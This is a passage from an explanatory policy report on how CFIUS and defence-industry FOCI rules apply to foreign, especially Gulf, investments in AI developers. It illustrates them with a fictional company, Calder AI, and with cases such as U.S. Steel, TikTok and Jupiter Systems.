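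On the commercial exemption, CODSIA wants the department to name the senior official, define the sensitive categories and warn bidders early if the exemption won't apply. It fears that officials will otherwise remove the exemption from whole categories of products. This is a realistic concern for AI developers, since an official could decide that all language models used by the military involve sensitive data. FDD would probably welcome that result. The two groups disagree partly about whether the department should look for risk in the contract or in the company.

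Some critics also fear that companies could lose contracts unfairly. Before the proposal came out, Pillsbury warned that the rule might "be used to eliminate competitors pre-award". CODSIA asks the department not to let the rule become a preference for American-owned companies. For example, a main contractor in a hurry might choose a subcontractor that already has eligible status over a better AI developer still waiting for DCSA to review its Gulf investors. The developer would lose the work even if DCSA later found no problem.

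Nobody can yet show how often this would happen. The instruction offers some protection, because DCSA must explain in detail why it thinks a risk cannot be mitigated. Buying offices must also report each year how many awards they refused or ended because of FOCI, but those reports go to the department's own intelligence and security office, and the instruction doesn't require anyone to publish them.

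The department and CODSIA also disagree about cost. The department expects each bidder to spend about ten minutes confirming that its information is up to date, at a total cost of $168,534 a year for all bidders. CODSIA replies that a company with complicated ownership may need lawyers, investors and security staff to check the answers. Ten minutes seems far too short for a developer with dozens of foreign investors, although it might be enough for a company with a few American owners.

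### Possible changes in Congress

Congress may widen the rule before the department has much experience with it. Section 820 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000, according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026). As of July 2026, the full Senate had not voted on the bill.

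The lower threshold would extend checks to Calder's $4 million custom contract and many small trials of new AI tools. It would keep the commercial exclusion, so a developer could still sell far larger amounts of standard model access without a check unless an official required one.

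## Deciding whether CFIUS can review an investment

CFIUS can review a foreign investment in an AI developer only if the deal could give a foreign person control of a US business or gives a foreign person certain rights in a TID US business. A TID US business is one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put both conditions into part 800, the main CFIUS regulations.

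CFIUS does not issue advisory opinions on whether it can review a transaction, according to the Treasury Department's *Voluntary Notice Filing Instructions Part 800*, so companies have to apply the tests themselves. A developer that wants a definite answer must file, and CFIUS will tell the developer if the deal falls outside the committee's powers.

### Control

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control*, a foreign person controls a company if it has the power to decide important matters there, even if it never uses that power. For an AI developer, the most relevant matters are:

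- Selling or pledging its main assets
- Closing or moving research facilities
- Approving the budget, major spending, and new issues of shares or debt
- Entering or ending significant contracts
- Setting policy on confidential technical information
- Appointing or dismissing senior managers, or staff with access to sensitive technology

An investor can gain control of a company through a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a contract or a special share. If a foreign fund held a share like the Class F share that Anthropic's founders own, it would control the company no matter how little it had paid.

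The rights attached to a stake often matter more than its size. The table gives worked examples from the regulations. The last comes from *Transactions that are covered control transactions* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Foreign investor's stake | Other terms | Does the control test apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | Can veto the dismissal of senior executives, among other vetoes | Yes |
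| 13 percent | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20 percent | An irrevocable agreement to stay passive, and two standard protections | No |
| 50 percent | A promise not to use its votes for ten years | Yes |

The last two investors both agree to stay out of the company's affairs, but a ten-year agreement expires. A Gulf fund that wants to avoid the control test by waiving its rights should therefore waive them permanently.

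Six common protections for minority shareholders do not amount to control by themselves:

1. Blocking a sale or pledge of all or substantially all the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy
2. Blocking contracts between the company and its majority investors
3. Blocking company guarantees of the majority investors' debts
4. Buying more shares to avoid dilution when the company issues new ones
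5. Blocking changes to the existing rights of the investor's own class of shares
6. Blocking amendments to the company's charter that would affect the first five

CFIUS considers any other protection case by case. This matters to AI developers because investors in private companies sometimes ask for a veto over new share issues. A veto over every new funding round would go much further than the fifth protection, which lets a fund defend its existing rights. Issuing equity is also one of the important matters in the control test.

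CFIUS can also consider several investors together. If five unrelated foreign investors each hold 10 percent of a company, none of them controls it alone, but they control it together if they have even an informal arrangement to vote as a bloc. Officials look at whether the same foreign government controls several of the investors. They could ask whether this is true of the Abu Dhabi investors in SpaceX, although Elon Musk's large majority of the votes would leave even a united bloc with little power.

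### Smaller investments that bring access or influence

The second test has no minimum stake. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations, a non-controlling investment in a TID US business is a "covered investment" if it gives the foreign investor any of these:

- A board seat, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to the board
- Access to material non-public technical information
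- Involvement, other than by voting its shares, in important decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data

The FOCI regulations leave the status of board observers unclear, but CFIUS can plainly review an investment that comes with an observer's seat. In one official example, a foreign company buys 4 percent of a manufacturer of critical technology and gets the right to observe board meetings, which is enough for CFIUS to review the investment.

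Technical information counts only if it isn't public and either is necessary to develop or make a critical technology or reveals how certain infrastructure works. Financial results don't count, and neither does a bare notice that the company has finished a prototype. A developer could probably tell a fund that it had finished a training run, but sharing the methods used in the run might bring the investment under review.

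The methods needed to build a model legally count as "material non-public technical information" only if the model is itself a critical technology. If it isn't, a fund could receive a developer's training methods, however valuable, without meeting the second test, provided it had no other relevant rights.

"Involvement" includes giving advice, being consulted or providing input into a final decision, even if the investor never uses the opportunity. A right to be consulted about licensing a critical technology therefore counts. The soft power that Amodei described is harder to classify because it gives an investor no right to take part in decisions. Regular private consultations about who may use a model would come closer to counting as involvement.

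Some investors from close allies are exempt from this second test, though not from the control test. The Treasury's list of excepted countries has consisted of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. As with the FOCI exemption for close allies, a Gulf fund would not qualify by investing through a London subsidiary.

A Gulf fund can also invest through someone else's fund. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific clarification for investment funds*, it can sit on that fund's advisory board without making a covered investment. This exception requires that the fund's manager not be a foreign person and that the Gulf fund have no control over the manager's decisions and no special access to the developer. SoftBank's Vision Fund would be a poor fit because a Japanese company runs it.

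### The 10 percent exception

A foreign person can hold up to 10 percent of a company's votes without meeting the control test if it invests "solely for the purpose of passive investment". The investor must not intend to exercise control, and it must not have rights that would give it control or any of the access or influence that would make the deal a covered investment. It must also continue to act as a passive investor after the purchase.

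A stake of 10 percent or less qualifies for the exception only if the investor is also passive. An investor with 5 percent and one of eleven board seats is not passive, although it may not have control either. A stake above 10 percent rules out the exception but does not automatically bring the deal under review. The parties must then work out whether the investor's votes and other rights could give it control.

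A fund that invests only for a financial return can stay outside CFIUS review quite easily. Amodei wanted this type of investment for Anthropic.

### When an AI developer is a TID US business

A developer can qualify because of its technology or its data. The infrastructure category covers specific functions at listed assets, such as operating an internet exchange point, and will rarely be the reason a company that mainly builds models qualifies.

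The CFIUS regulations define critical technologies mainly by reference to the export-control lists rather than a list of their own. Critical technologies include items on the Commerce Control List that the government controls for national security, regional stability and certain other reasons.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added an export control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. But the announcement did not itself remove the entry from the export control list, and the CFIUS definition of critical technology depends on what that list includes. A developer should check the current list before it signs a deal and, if the entry is still there, assume that its most powerful models may count as critical technologies. Without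 that entry, the weights of an ordinary commercial model would probably not count.

A model built for a weapons system could still count as a critical technology, because the category also includes anything on the US Munitions List. This is one way a developer's defence work could widen CFIUS's power over its investors.

Advanced AI chips are on the Commerce Control List, but a developer does not qualify merely by buying them. It must produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop the technology, so a developer that designs its own advanced chips could qualify. In an official example, a company that checks whether a bought component fits its product is not "testing" that component.

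Some encryption software is also on the list for national security reasons, so a developer could qualify because of security features that have little to do with AI. SpaceX qualifies regardless because it builds rockets.

Chatbot conversations do not automatically count as sensitive personal data. One category of that data covers private messages, but only those between users of a service whose main purposes include communication with other people. A conversation with a model does not fit that description well.

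What people tell a chatbot may fit other categories, such as health or financial distress. A developer qualifies if, at any point in the previous year, it held identifiable data of these kinds on more than one million people, including American citizens. It must add the categories together, so health data on 700,000 people and financial data on another 400,000 would be enough. Encrypted data is excluded only if the developer cannot decrypt it. A developer with a very popular chatbot will probably exceed the threshold.

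The one-million threshold does not apply if a company tailors its products to defence, intelligence or homeland security agencies. A discount and marketing campaign aimed only at uniformed military personnel counts as tailoring, but a general discount for public employees does not. A special version of a model for an intelligence agency would almost certainly count.

A cleared developer may even qualify as a TID US business because of its own personnel files. Data about a company's own employees is normally exempt, but the exemption does not cover government contractors' employees who hold security clearances, and clearance status is a category of sensitive data. Most developers doing classified work are therefore likely to be TID US businesses, even if their models are not critical technologies.

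### Loans, convertible notes and listed shares

CFIUS has less power than DCSA over influence that comes without shares. An ordinary foreign loan is not a covered transaction, even if the lender takes security over the company's assets. CFIUS will accept a filing about such a loan only when a default or similar event makes it likely that the lender will gain either control of the company or shares with the relevant rights. CFIUS can sometimes review a loan from the start if it gives the lender a board seat and a share of the profits.

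CFIUS also cannot review most contracts. Neither a licence to use an American company's technology nor a long-term supply agreement is a takeover. CFIUS would not normally be able to review an agreement to rent computing power in Abu Dhabi, although the agreement could create a FOCI problem. It might be able to review a joint venture if the developer contributed part of its American business and a foreign partner could control that part.

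Convertible notes and similar instruments are harder to classify. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Timing rule for a contingent equity interest* directs CFIUS to consider how soon the investor could convert, whether it controls the timing, and whether the resulting stake and rights can be calculated yet. If a fund could convert its notes into half of a company at any time after six months, the committee could count those shares immediately. It would disregard notes that convert only after an event outside the fund's control and into an unknown number of shares, at least until conversion approached.

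Start-ups often raise money through a SAFE, an agreement that gives the investor shares at a later funding round. National Law Review's *Is Your SAFE Transaction Safe from CFIUS?* (2025) warns that CFIUS could count those future shares from the day of the agreement, partly because experienced investors can predict which rights they will get. This caution is unsurprising from a law firm that advises on such deals. The official example of notes with an uncertain conversion is more reassuring, but a side letter promising a board seat would make the investor's future rights much clearer.

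The tests do not change when a developer lists its shares. A foreign fund that buys 7 percent of a listed company on the open market, purely as a passive investment, meets neither test. Purchases in the offering itself have no general exemption, though banks acting as underwriters are exempt. If a fund negotiates a private purchase alongside the listing, the parties need to check the side agreements for the same rights they would look for in any private round.

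Later purchases can also escape review. If CFIUS has cleared a fund's 4 percent stake with an observer's seat, the fund can buy another 5 percent without making a new covered investment, as long as it gets no new rights and no control. If the second purchase brings a board seat, CFIUS can review it. CFIUS can also review a change in an existing shareholder's rights when the shareholder buys nothing, such as when the developer later gives it a seat or access to technical information. AI developers that raise money every few months therefore need to track investors' rights as carefully as their percentages.

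### When the parties must file

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations* requires a filing in two situations, both involving a TID US business.

The first rule requires the parties to file if a foreign person acquires at least 25 percent of the votes and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of that foreign person. Both figures include indirect holdings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial interest*, a parent with at least half of a company's votes counts as owning all of it. So if a state owns 75 percent of a holding company that owns 51 percent of the investor, the state's interest is 75 percent. If the holding company owns only 49 percent and has no other rights that would make it a parent, the state's interest is 36.75 percent (0.75 × 0.49), which is below the threshold.

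No known Gulf investment in the three main developers is close to 25 percent. A quarter of Anthropic would have cost about $241 billion at its May 2026 valuation. The 25 percent trigger was evidently not designed for small stakes in very large companies.

The second trigger concerns critical technology and has no minimum stake for the direct investor. The parties must file if the deal meets either jurisdiction test and the developer would need a US export authorisation to send its technology to the investor. They must apply the same export test to anyone who holds 25 percent or more of the investor, adding together the stakes of holders controlled by the same state. A fund with 1 percent of a developer and an observer's seat could have to file if the developer designed chips that required a licence for export to the fund's country.

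The parties must usually ignore exceptions to the licensing rules in this check, but three exceptions remove the duty to file. One of these covers many encryption products, so a developer's encryption can make it a TID US business without the parties having to file.

A foreign owner is exempt from filing under the second trigger if it invests solely and directly through a company that has a valid clearance and operates under a FOCI agreement (an SCA, SSA, proxy agreement or voting trust). Leonardo could use this exemption if it invested in an AI developer only through Leonardo DRS.

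The parties must make any compulsory filing at least 30 days before the deal is complete. Lawyers once tried to get around this by transferring the shares first and making the board seat conditional on CFIUS approval. CFIUS responded that the deal is complete on the day the investor receives any of the shares, as National Law Review explains. A developer that needs money quickly therefore cannot take the investment first and file later.

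### The timetable and deals nobody filed

A full notice can take up to 120 days: 45 for the review, 45 for the investigation, 15 for an extension and 15 for the President's decision. Preparation time is additional, because the 120 days start only when CFIUS accepts the notice as complete. If the parties agree in writing that the deal is reviewable, the committee must comment on a draft or accept the formal notice within ten business days. A government shutdown can pause these deadlines.

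The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for notices* requires an investigation of any deal that could give a foreign government control, unless senior officials at the Treasury and the lead agency decide that the deal will not harm national security. This rule does not apply to a minority investment that gives a state fund no control.

When the parties to a deal don't file, CFIUS can ask them for information and then request a notice. A member department can also start a review itself by filing an agency notice. Once three years have passed since the deal was completed, only the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the committee, can file an agency notice, in consultation with the other members and with no final time limit. MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and outsiders don't know whether anyone filed. If nobody did and the deal was reviewable, any member department could start a review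 until about October 2027, and the Treasury Secretary could still do so after that.

A rule change in November 2024 also expanded the information CFIUS can request about deals that were not filed with it, according to Dechert. National Law Review warns that these inquiries can last months or years and make new investors nervous, which could be expensive for a private developer in the middle of a funding round.

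AI deals are likely to attract CFIUS's attention. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said in June 2026 that AI was "top of mind for us" (MLex, 2026). He mentioned models trained on personal data, possible military uses and the data centres used for AI. CFIUS can act on these concerns only if the deal is a covered transaction.

### What the new investment policy offers Gulf funds

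Besides easing reviews for friendly investors, the America First Investment Policy encourages passive investment and commits the government to faster environmental reviews for investments over $1 billion in the United States. Faster environmental reviews could help a Gulf fund that wants to build American data centres.

The policy also has a restrictive side. Dechert notes that it calls for considering wider CFIUS powers over greenfield investments, in which a foreign company builds a new business instead of buying an existing one. CFIUS generally cannot review these now unless they involve sensitive real estate. If Congress or the Treasury extended its powers, CFIUS could review a Gulf-funded data centre that is outside its jurisdiction today.

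Under its Known Investor Program, the Treasury plans to collect information about an investor before the investor has a deal to file. This could save a lot of repetition, because a full notice requires career histories and passport details for the directors and senior officers of the investor and its parents, along with details of any foreign government's rights to appoint them. Investors from the United Arab Emirates have more to gain than most because they file often.

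A fund would probably have to reveal more about its business in China in return. MGX might find that harder than a fund with few technology partnerships, because its co-founder G42 has its own international dealings. The Treasury has not yet finalized the procedures.

Neither initiative makes a Gulf state an excepted country or removes the duty to file. They offer little to a fund that buys a small passive stake, because CFIUS normally cannot review that purchase. They would be more useful to a fund that wants a board seat or plans to buy whole companies.

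### When FOCI talks fail

If an investment requires both reviews, DCSA and CFIUS work separately but at the same time. The developer must list its FOCI filings in its CFIUS notice, so the committee knows about its talks with DCSA. Under part 117, DCSA may recommend a full CFIUS investigation if it and the developer cannot agree on the main terms of a FOCI plan, or if the developer does not meet its FOCI reporting duties.

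DCSA has no vote on the committee, but CFIUS must investigate if DCSA's parent, the Department of Defense, advises that the deal threatens national security and that the threat has not been mitigated. The department does not need a majority of the committee to agree.

The FOCI and CFIUS timetables make such a recommendation more likely. Proposing a FOCI plan and getting DCSA's response can take 60 days, longer than CFIUS's initial review, so even talks that are going well could be unfinished when the committee has to decide whether to investigate. A developer can reduce this risk by sending DCSA its plan before it files with CFIUS.

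Once the dispute reaches CFIUS, the company may no longer be able to keep the investor just by giving up its clearance. But DCSA's recommendation cannot give CFIUS jurisdiction. If the FOCI problem comes from an ordinary loan or a large foreign customer, CFIUS may have no transaction to investigate.

### Calder's four investments under the CFIUS tests

Calder AI is a fictional developer whose only significant foreign investor is a Gulf state fund. It is probably a TID US business because it tailors its models to an intelligence agency and will hold clearance records. The table is based on the assumptions that Calder is a TID US business and that the fund's government owns the fund outright.

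| Case | Control? | Covered investment? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 percent, non-voting, no other rights | No | No | No |
| B: 12 percent of the votes, no board seat | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| C: 12 percent and one of nine directors | Probably not | Yes | Only if the critical technology trigger applies |
| D: 60 percent of the votes | Yes | No, because the control test applies instead | Yes |

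CFIUS cannot review Case A unless the fund has undisclosed rights or gains new ones later. Calder might still need a FOCI measure because of its other ties to the fund's government.

In case B, the fund's stake is too large for the 10 percent exception. CFIUS would have to consider whether 12 percent was a dominant minority. That is unlikely if a few American shareholders hold large stakes, and more plausible if thousands of people hold the rest. Under cumulative voting, the fund could elect a director with its own votes, and the regulations do not settle whether that power is equivalent to a right to nominate one. If the fund asked for an observer's seat, the investment would clearly become reviewable.

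Case C is close to the official example in which an investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control. The board seat still makes it a covered investment. The government trigger does not apply at 12 percent, so the parties would have to file only if Calder made a critical technology that needed authorisation for export to the fund's country. They might file voluntarily anyway, since CFIUS could otherwise review the deal years later. If the fund could also veto Calder's budget or its choice of chief executive, the deal would become a control transaction.

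In case D, the parties must file, and CFIUS must investigate unless senior officials decide that there is no danger. DCSA would probably require a proxy agreement, under which three Americans with clearances would cast all the votes the fund had bought. CFIUS could still review the deal because it can review a purchase that could give a foreign person control, regardless of who the parties agree will cast the votes. Calder would therefore need to satisfy both DCSA and CFIUS.

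## Setting and enforcing CFIUS conditions

CFIUS can negotiate conditions with the parties to a deal or impose them by order. The parties usually accept them in a national security agreement, though some sign a letter of assurance instead. Conditions can bind the American company as well as its foreign investor, so they can change how an AI developer is run.

### From risk to agreement

CFIUS can set conditions only after analysing the risk and finding that other laws do not deal with it adequately. In its risk framework, CFIUS divides the analysis into three parts and requires credible evidence of the risk:

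- **Threat:** the foreign person's intent and capability to harm US national security
- **Vulnerability:** how far the nature of the American business exposes national security to harm
- **Consequence:** the effects that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability

Suppose a Gulf fund with Chinese business partners wants to appoint a director at Calder AI, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections. The threat would depend on the fund's ability and motive to pass Calder's training methods to those partners. The vulnerability would be the methods and a director's ability to ask for them. The consequence might be better Chinese military software. If directors never received technical information, the vulnerability would be much smaller, even if officials still worried about the fund's partners.

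After CFIUS accepts a notice, the Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to supply a threat analysis, which must identify any gaps in the intelligence. CFIUS staff have published a risk matrix with eight common categories of risk. A large AI developer could fall into several of them because its chatbot holds personal data, its model weights are sensitive technology, and the armed forces may come to depend on its products. CFIUS warns that the matrix is only illustrative and that the committee may ask for very different terms in a particular case.

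CFIUS can act before its review ends by suspending a pending deal or setting interim conditions on one that has already closed. In 2019 it fined a company $750,000 for failing to restrict and monitor access to protected data, as an interim order required.

A lead agency chosen by the Treasury negotiates the final terms. Since a rule change in November 2024, CFIUS has been able to give the parties as little as three business days to respond to each proposal, according to Dechert. That is little time for a developer that has to consult a state fund and its other investors. Parties that need longer often withdraw and refile their notice, if CFIUS agrees.

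Under section 721, the agreement must resolve the security concern, and CFIUS must consider whether its terms are reasonably calculated to be effective, to let officials verify compliance, and to make monitoring and enforcement workable. A fund's promise not to influence Calder's decisions about releasing models would be hard to verify. A ban on the fund's staff using a particular computing cluster would be easier to check because an auditor could review the access logs.

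CFIUS must also write a plan for monitoring each agreement. The plan specifies which agency is in charge, how and how often it will check compliance, and what will happen if the parties do not cooperate. Each agreement binds any later owner of the business until it expires or CFIUS ends it.

### Types of condition

CFIUS does not publish its agreements, but it does publish a list of penalties that describes the violations it has punished, usually without naming the company. These descriptions are some of the best public evidence of what the agreements contain. The examples below come from that list.

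| What the condition changes | What CFIUS can require | Example from a penalty case |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Security directors, a security committee, a proxy agreement or a voting trust | Majority shareholders had all the independent directors removed, which left no security director and no working committee ($8.5 million, 2024) |
| The investor's rights | Approval before it buys more shares or gains new rights, or the sale of its stake | Two companies missed deadlines for the foreign investor to sell its interest ($200,000 and $100,000, 2023) |
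| Access | Limits on who can reach data, source code, networks, buildings and staff | The parties failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary ($18 million, part of which CFIUS could waive, 2024) |
| Oversight | Monitors, audits, reports and government consent to certain decisions | A company failed to set up security policies and send adequate reports ($1 million, 2018) |

**Board conditions** resemble the committees and independent directors in FOCI agreements. CFIUS expects appointees to act in what they reasonably believe is the US national security interest. They must also be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company present. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the annual report for 2025 is the first to name proxy agreements as a way to reduce risk. CFIUS could use one to let a foreign investor keep its money in a company when it would otherwise block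 the deal.

**Limits on the investor's rights** could include restricting a Gulf fund to non-voting shares, refusing it an observer's seat or capping its stake. The published examples do not name the first two, but section 721 allows any condition that reduces a risk arising from the deal. The examples do include government approval for any increase in the investor's ownership or rights. AI developers raise money often, so a fund under this condition could regularly need approval to buy more shares.

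**Access conditions** can apply to the whole company or to one sensitive part of it. CFIUS's annual report lists as examples separate computer networks, facilities located only in the United States and advance approval for visits by foreign nationals. The presidential order against Suirui, the Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems, immediately restricted its access to Jupiter's private source code, technical information, IT systems and American facilities (Paul, Weiss, 2026). Similar conditions at an AI developer would keep an investor from accessing model weights, training methods and users' conversations.

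**Oversight conditions** let the government check the company's work or approve its decisions. If the parties hire an outside monitor, CFIUS must make sure the monitor owes them no fiduciary duty. Some companies must promise to keep supplying the government for a set period and to consult it before certain business decisions. Under such terms, Calder might have to consult officials before it retired a model that a military system still used.

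The risk matrix also suggests requiring a company to keep its existing design and production processes. This may suit a factory that makes radar parts, but it would seriously burden a developer that changes its training methods with each new model.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The best-known oversight condition is the "golden share" that lets President Trump veto some of U.S. Steel's decisions. It comes from the national security agreement under which Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025.

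The deal's legal basis is section 721. After CFIUS's second review, President Trump issued an order that let the purchase go ahead on the agreement's terms. According to the law firm Weil, the agreement required U.S. Steel to issue the golden share to the President or his designee. U.S. Steel then wrote the President's powers into its corporate charter. The agreement is not public, so outsiders rely on the charter, the company's summary and officials' statements.

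The golden share is a single Class G preferred share. Under its terms, the government can appoint and remove one independent director, as Holland & Knight (2025) explain. U.S. Steel also needs the President's consent for certain decisions. Holland and Alper, reporting for Reuters, and the law firm Cravath list these among them:

- Reducing or delaying $14 billion of promised investment
- Moving production or jobs out of the United States
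- Closing or idling plants before certain dates
- Moving the company's headquarters

The golden share gives the government a say in the company's major decisions. According to Cravath's account of press reports, the share pays the government no part of the profits and the government cannot sell it, although the President had suggested that it gave Americans a 51 percent stake in the company.

These powers belong to Trump, or someone he designates, while he is president. They then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to the Associated Press's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*. In a November 2025 letter, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the share and named an under secretary of commerce as his designee.

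Golden shares are more common in Europe than in the United States. Britain has one in BAE Systems, whose American subsidiary operates under an SSA. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it is "not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews".

Most of the President's vetoes protect steel production and jobs in the United States rather than secrets. They still have some basis in section 721, which allows CFIUS to consider whether domestic industry can meet the needs of national defence. A future administration could make a similar argument to stop an AI developer from, for example, moving its main computing clusters abroad after a foreign takeover. Kirkland & Ellis advise against treating the U.S. Steel deal as a template, because it involved a lawsuit, a change of president and an unusually public review.

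### The TikTok joint venture

The agreement that kept TikTok running in the United States also combines limits on ownership, board seats and access, but it rests mainly on a different law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The act, passed in April 2024, required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. On 25 September 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that declared a proposed joint venture a "qualified divestiture" under the act. The order also delayed enforcement until 23 January 2026, and the deal closed the day before.

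In August 2020 Trump used Section 721 to order ByteDance to give up its American TikTok business because of its 2017 purchase of the video app Musical.ly. The 2026 joint venture, however, had to satisfy the 2024 act. Its terms therefore show what the administration would accept in a sensitive deal, but they do not prove that CFIUS would accept them in an ordinary review.

Fortune (2025) reported the ownership from a memo by TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew. A group of new investors has half of the venture:

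| Owner | Stake |
|---|---|
| Oracle, an American software company | 15 percent |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15 percent |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund | 15 percent |
| Other new investors, including Michael Dell's family office | 5 percent |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1 percent |
| ByteDance | 19.9 percent |

The terms announced by the White House required ByteDance to hold less than 20 percent of the venture. According to TechInformed, ByteDance can choose one of the seven directors but has no place on the security committee. Oracle is the security partner, and the venture has promised safeguards for data, the recommendation algorithm, content moderation and software.

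MGX has a stronger position than a passive investor because it is one of three managing investors, according to Chain Store Age, and its chief strategy and safety officer, David Scott, sits on the board. The administration let a fund chaired by the Emirati national security adviser take 15 percent and a board seat in a company with 200 million American users. The 2024 act targets apps controlled from listed adversary countries such as China, and the United Arab Emirates is not on the list.

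If MGX wanted a board seat at one of the AI developers it has invested in, it could cite TikTok as a precedent. CFIUS could reasonably answer that a video app and a leading AI developer carry different risks, especially from technology transfer.

The government also reportedly collected a multibillion-dollar fee from the investors, according to Canadian Lawyer's *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations*. A fee does not protect users' data, so it would be hard to justify as a security condition under section 721.

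### How often CFIUS sets conditions

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 in 2024, according to its annual report published on 7 August 2026. Of the 140 short declarations, it cleared 92 and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. Of the 207 notices, 114 went to a full investigation.

The parties withdrew 61 notices, mostly after CFIUS told them that the deal posed a security risk. They refiled 51 and abandoned the other ten deals, three of them for commercial reasons. The other seven ended because CFIUS could not find conditions that would resolve the risk or because the parties rejected its terms. A count of formal prohibitions therefore leaves out most of the deals that end over security concerns.

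The law firms report different rates for conditions because they count different things:

| Rate | Deals counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 percent | 25 notices with any protective measure | All 207 notices |
| 7 percent | 15 notices cleared under an agreement | All 207 notices |
| 9 percent | The same 15 notices | Distinct deals, roughly 170 |

The last denominator is smaller because it counts each deal once, even if the parties withdrew and refiled their notice. The 25 notices include the 15 cleared deals, seven abandoned deals with protective measures, and three with interim measures, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

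The trend also depends on the measure. The 12 percent rate was unchanged from 2024, but the share of notices cleared with conditions fell from about 15 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025. The second measure is more useful to an investor that expects its deal to go through.

The firms also disagree about which deals the report's two presidential orders concerned. Kirkland & Ellis identifies them as U.S. Steel and Jupiter Systems, the two deals that presidents blocked during 2025. Dechert says both deals had already closed, which does not fit U.S. Steel. The Treasury's text supports Dechert, because it counts orders on notices filed in 2025 and separately mentions a deal filed in 2024 that matches U.S. Steel. The second order is probably the January 2026 order against HieFo, a Chinese-controlled company that had bought semiconductor assets from the American company EMCORE.

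Between 2023 and 2025, investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices, Saudi investors ten, and Qatari investors five. The report lists no Qatari notice for 2025, the year QIA invested in Anthropic. If QIA filed at all, it probably either used a declaration or filed a notice that was counted in another year. CFIUS recorded one Qatari transaction in 2025 involving a critical technology company, but it doesn't name the company.

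CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. A small investment in a little-known start-up might easily go unnoticed, but a Gulf fund's investment in a leading AI developer usually makes the news.

### Monitoring and penalties

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, enough to cover at most about one in six. The 2024 total of 79 visits was unusually high. MLex (2026) calculates an average of 39 visits a year for the other four years from 2021 to 2025, so the drop in 2025 looks more like a return to normal than a cutback in monitoring.

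Besides site visits, officials rely on company reports, outside auditors and the security staff that agreements require. Colin Costello, a lawyer who formerly represented the intelligence agencies at CFIUS, told MLex that companies report most violations themselves. Self-reporting saves the government work, but officials may never hear about a violation that a company misses or hides. GAO (2024) made five recommendations for improving CFIUS's capacity to monitor and enforce agreements, and the Treasury accepted them.

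The largest penalty to date is the $60 million that T-Mobile agreed to pay in 2024. T-Mobile, whose majority owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom, had signed a national security agreement in 2018 for its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not report some incidents promptly. It concluded that these failures had harmed national security.

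T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024) quotes the company as saying that the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests and that the data never left the law enforcement community. In their public accounts, neither side accuses Deutsche Telekom of taking the data. An AI developer could likewise face a large penalty for an ordinary security failure, even if its foreign investor had done nothing wrong.

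CFIUS imposed nearly $88 million in penalties in 2024, more than two thirds of it on T-Mobile. It has reported no penalties for 2025, although it formally found that parties had broken the mandatory filing rules in two cases. For minor first violations, it often sends a letter instead of a fine. One such letter went to a company that had failed to keep protected information on a separate network.

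The size of a penalty depends heavily on the circumstances. A company that twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website paid $990,000, nearly five times as much as a company that missed a deadline for selling the foreign stake. The first company's notice was missing for a long time and managers were involved, while the pandemic had made it harder for the second company to complete the sale.

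The maximum penalty for breaching an important term of an agreement is now $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). For an investment the size of HUMAIN's in xAI, the limit would be $3 billion. CFIUS can also reopen the deal, negotiate a plan to fix the breach, require the company to file future deals for up to five years, or ask a court for an injunction.

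### The forced sale of Jupiter Systems

The Justice Department's suit against Suirui and Jupiter Systems is its first to enforce a presidential order under section 721. Suirui bought Jupiter, whose customers include the US military, in 2020 without notifying CFIUS.

CFIUS asked for a notice in 2024. Its investigation found that a company on the US list of Chinese military companies held an indirect interest in the buyer, Suirui, and could appoint one of its directors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). CFIUS decided that no conditions could make the purchase safe. This approach could matter to a Gulf fund, because officials can also examine the fund's partners and part-owners.

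The President's order of 8 July 2025 gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter and gave CFIUS 30 days to object to any proposed buyer. According to the Department of Justice's complaint, CFIUS extended the deadline twice at the companies' request, until 3 February 2026. When that date passed without a sale, the department sued on 9 February and soon asked the court to put Jupiter under independent management.

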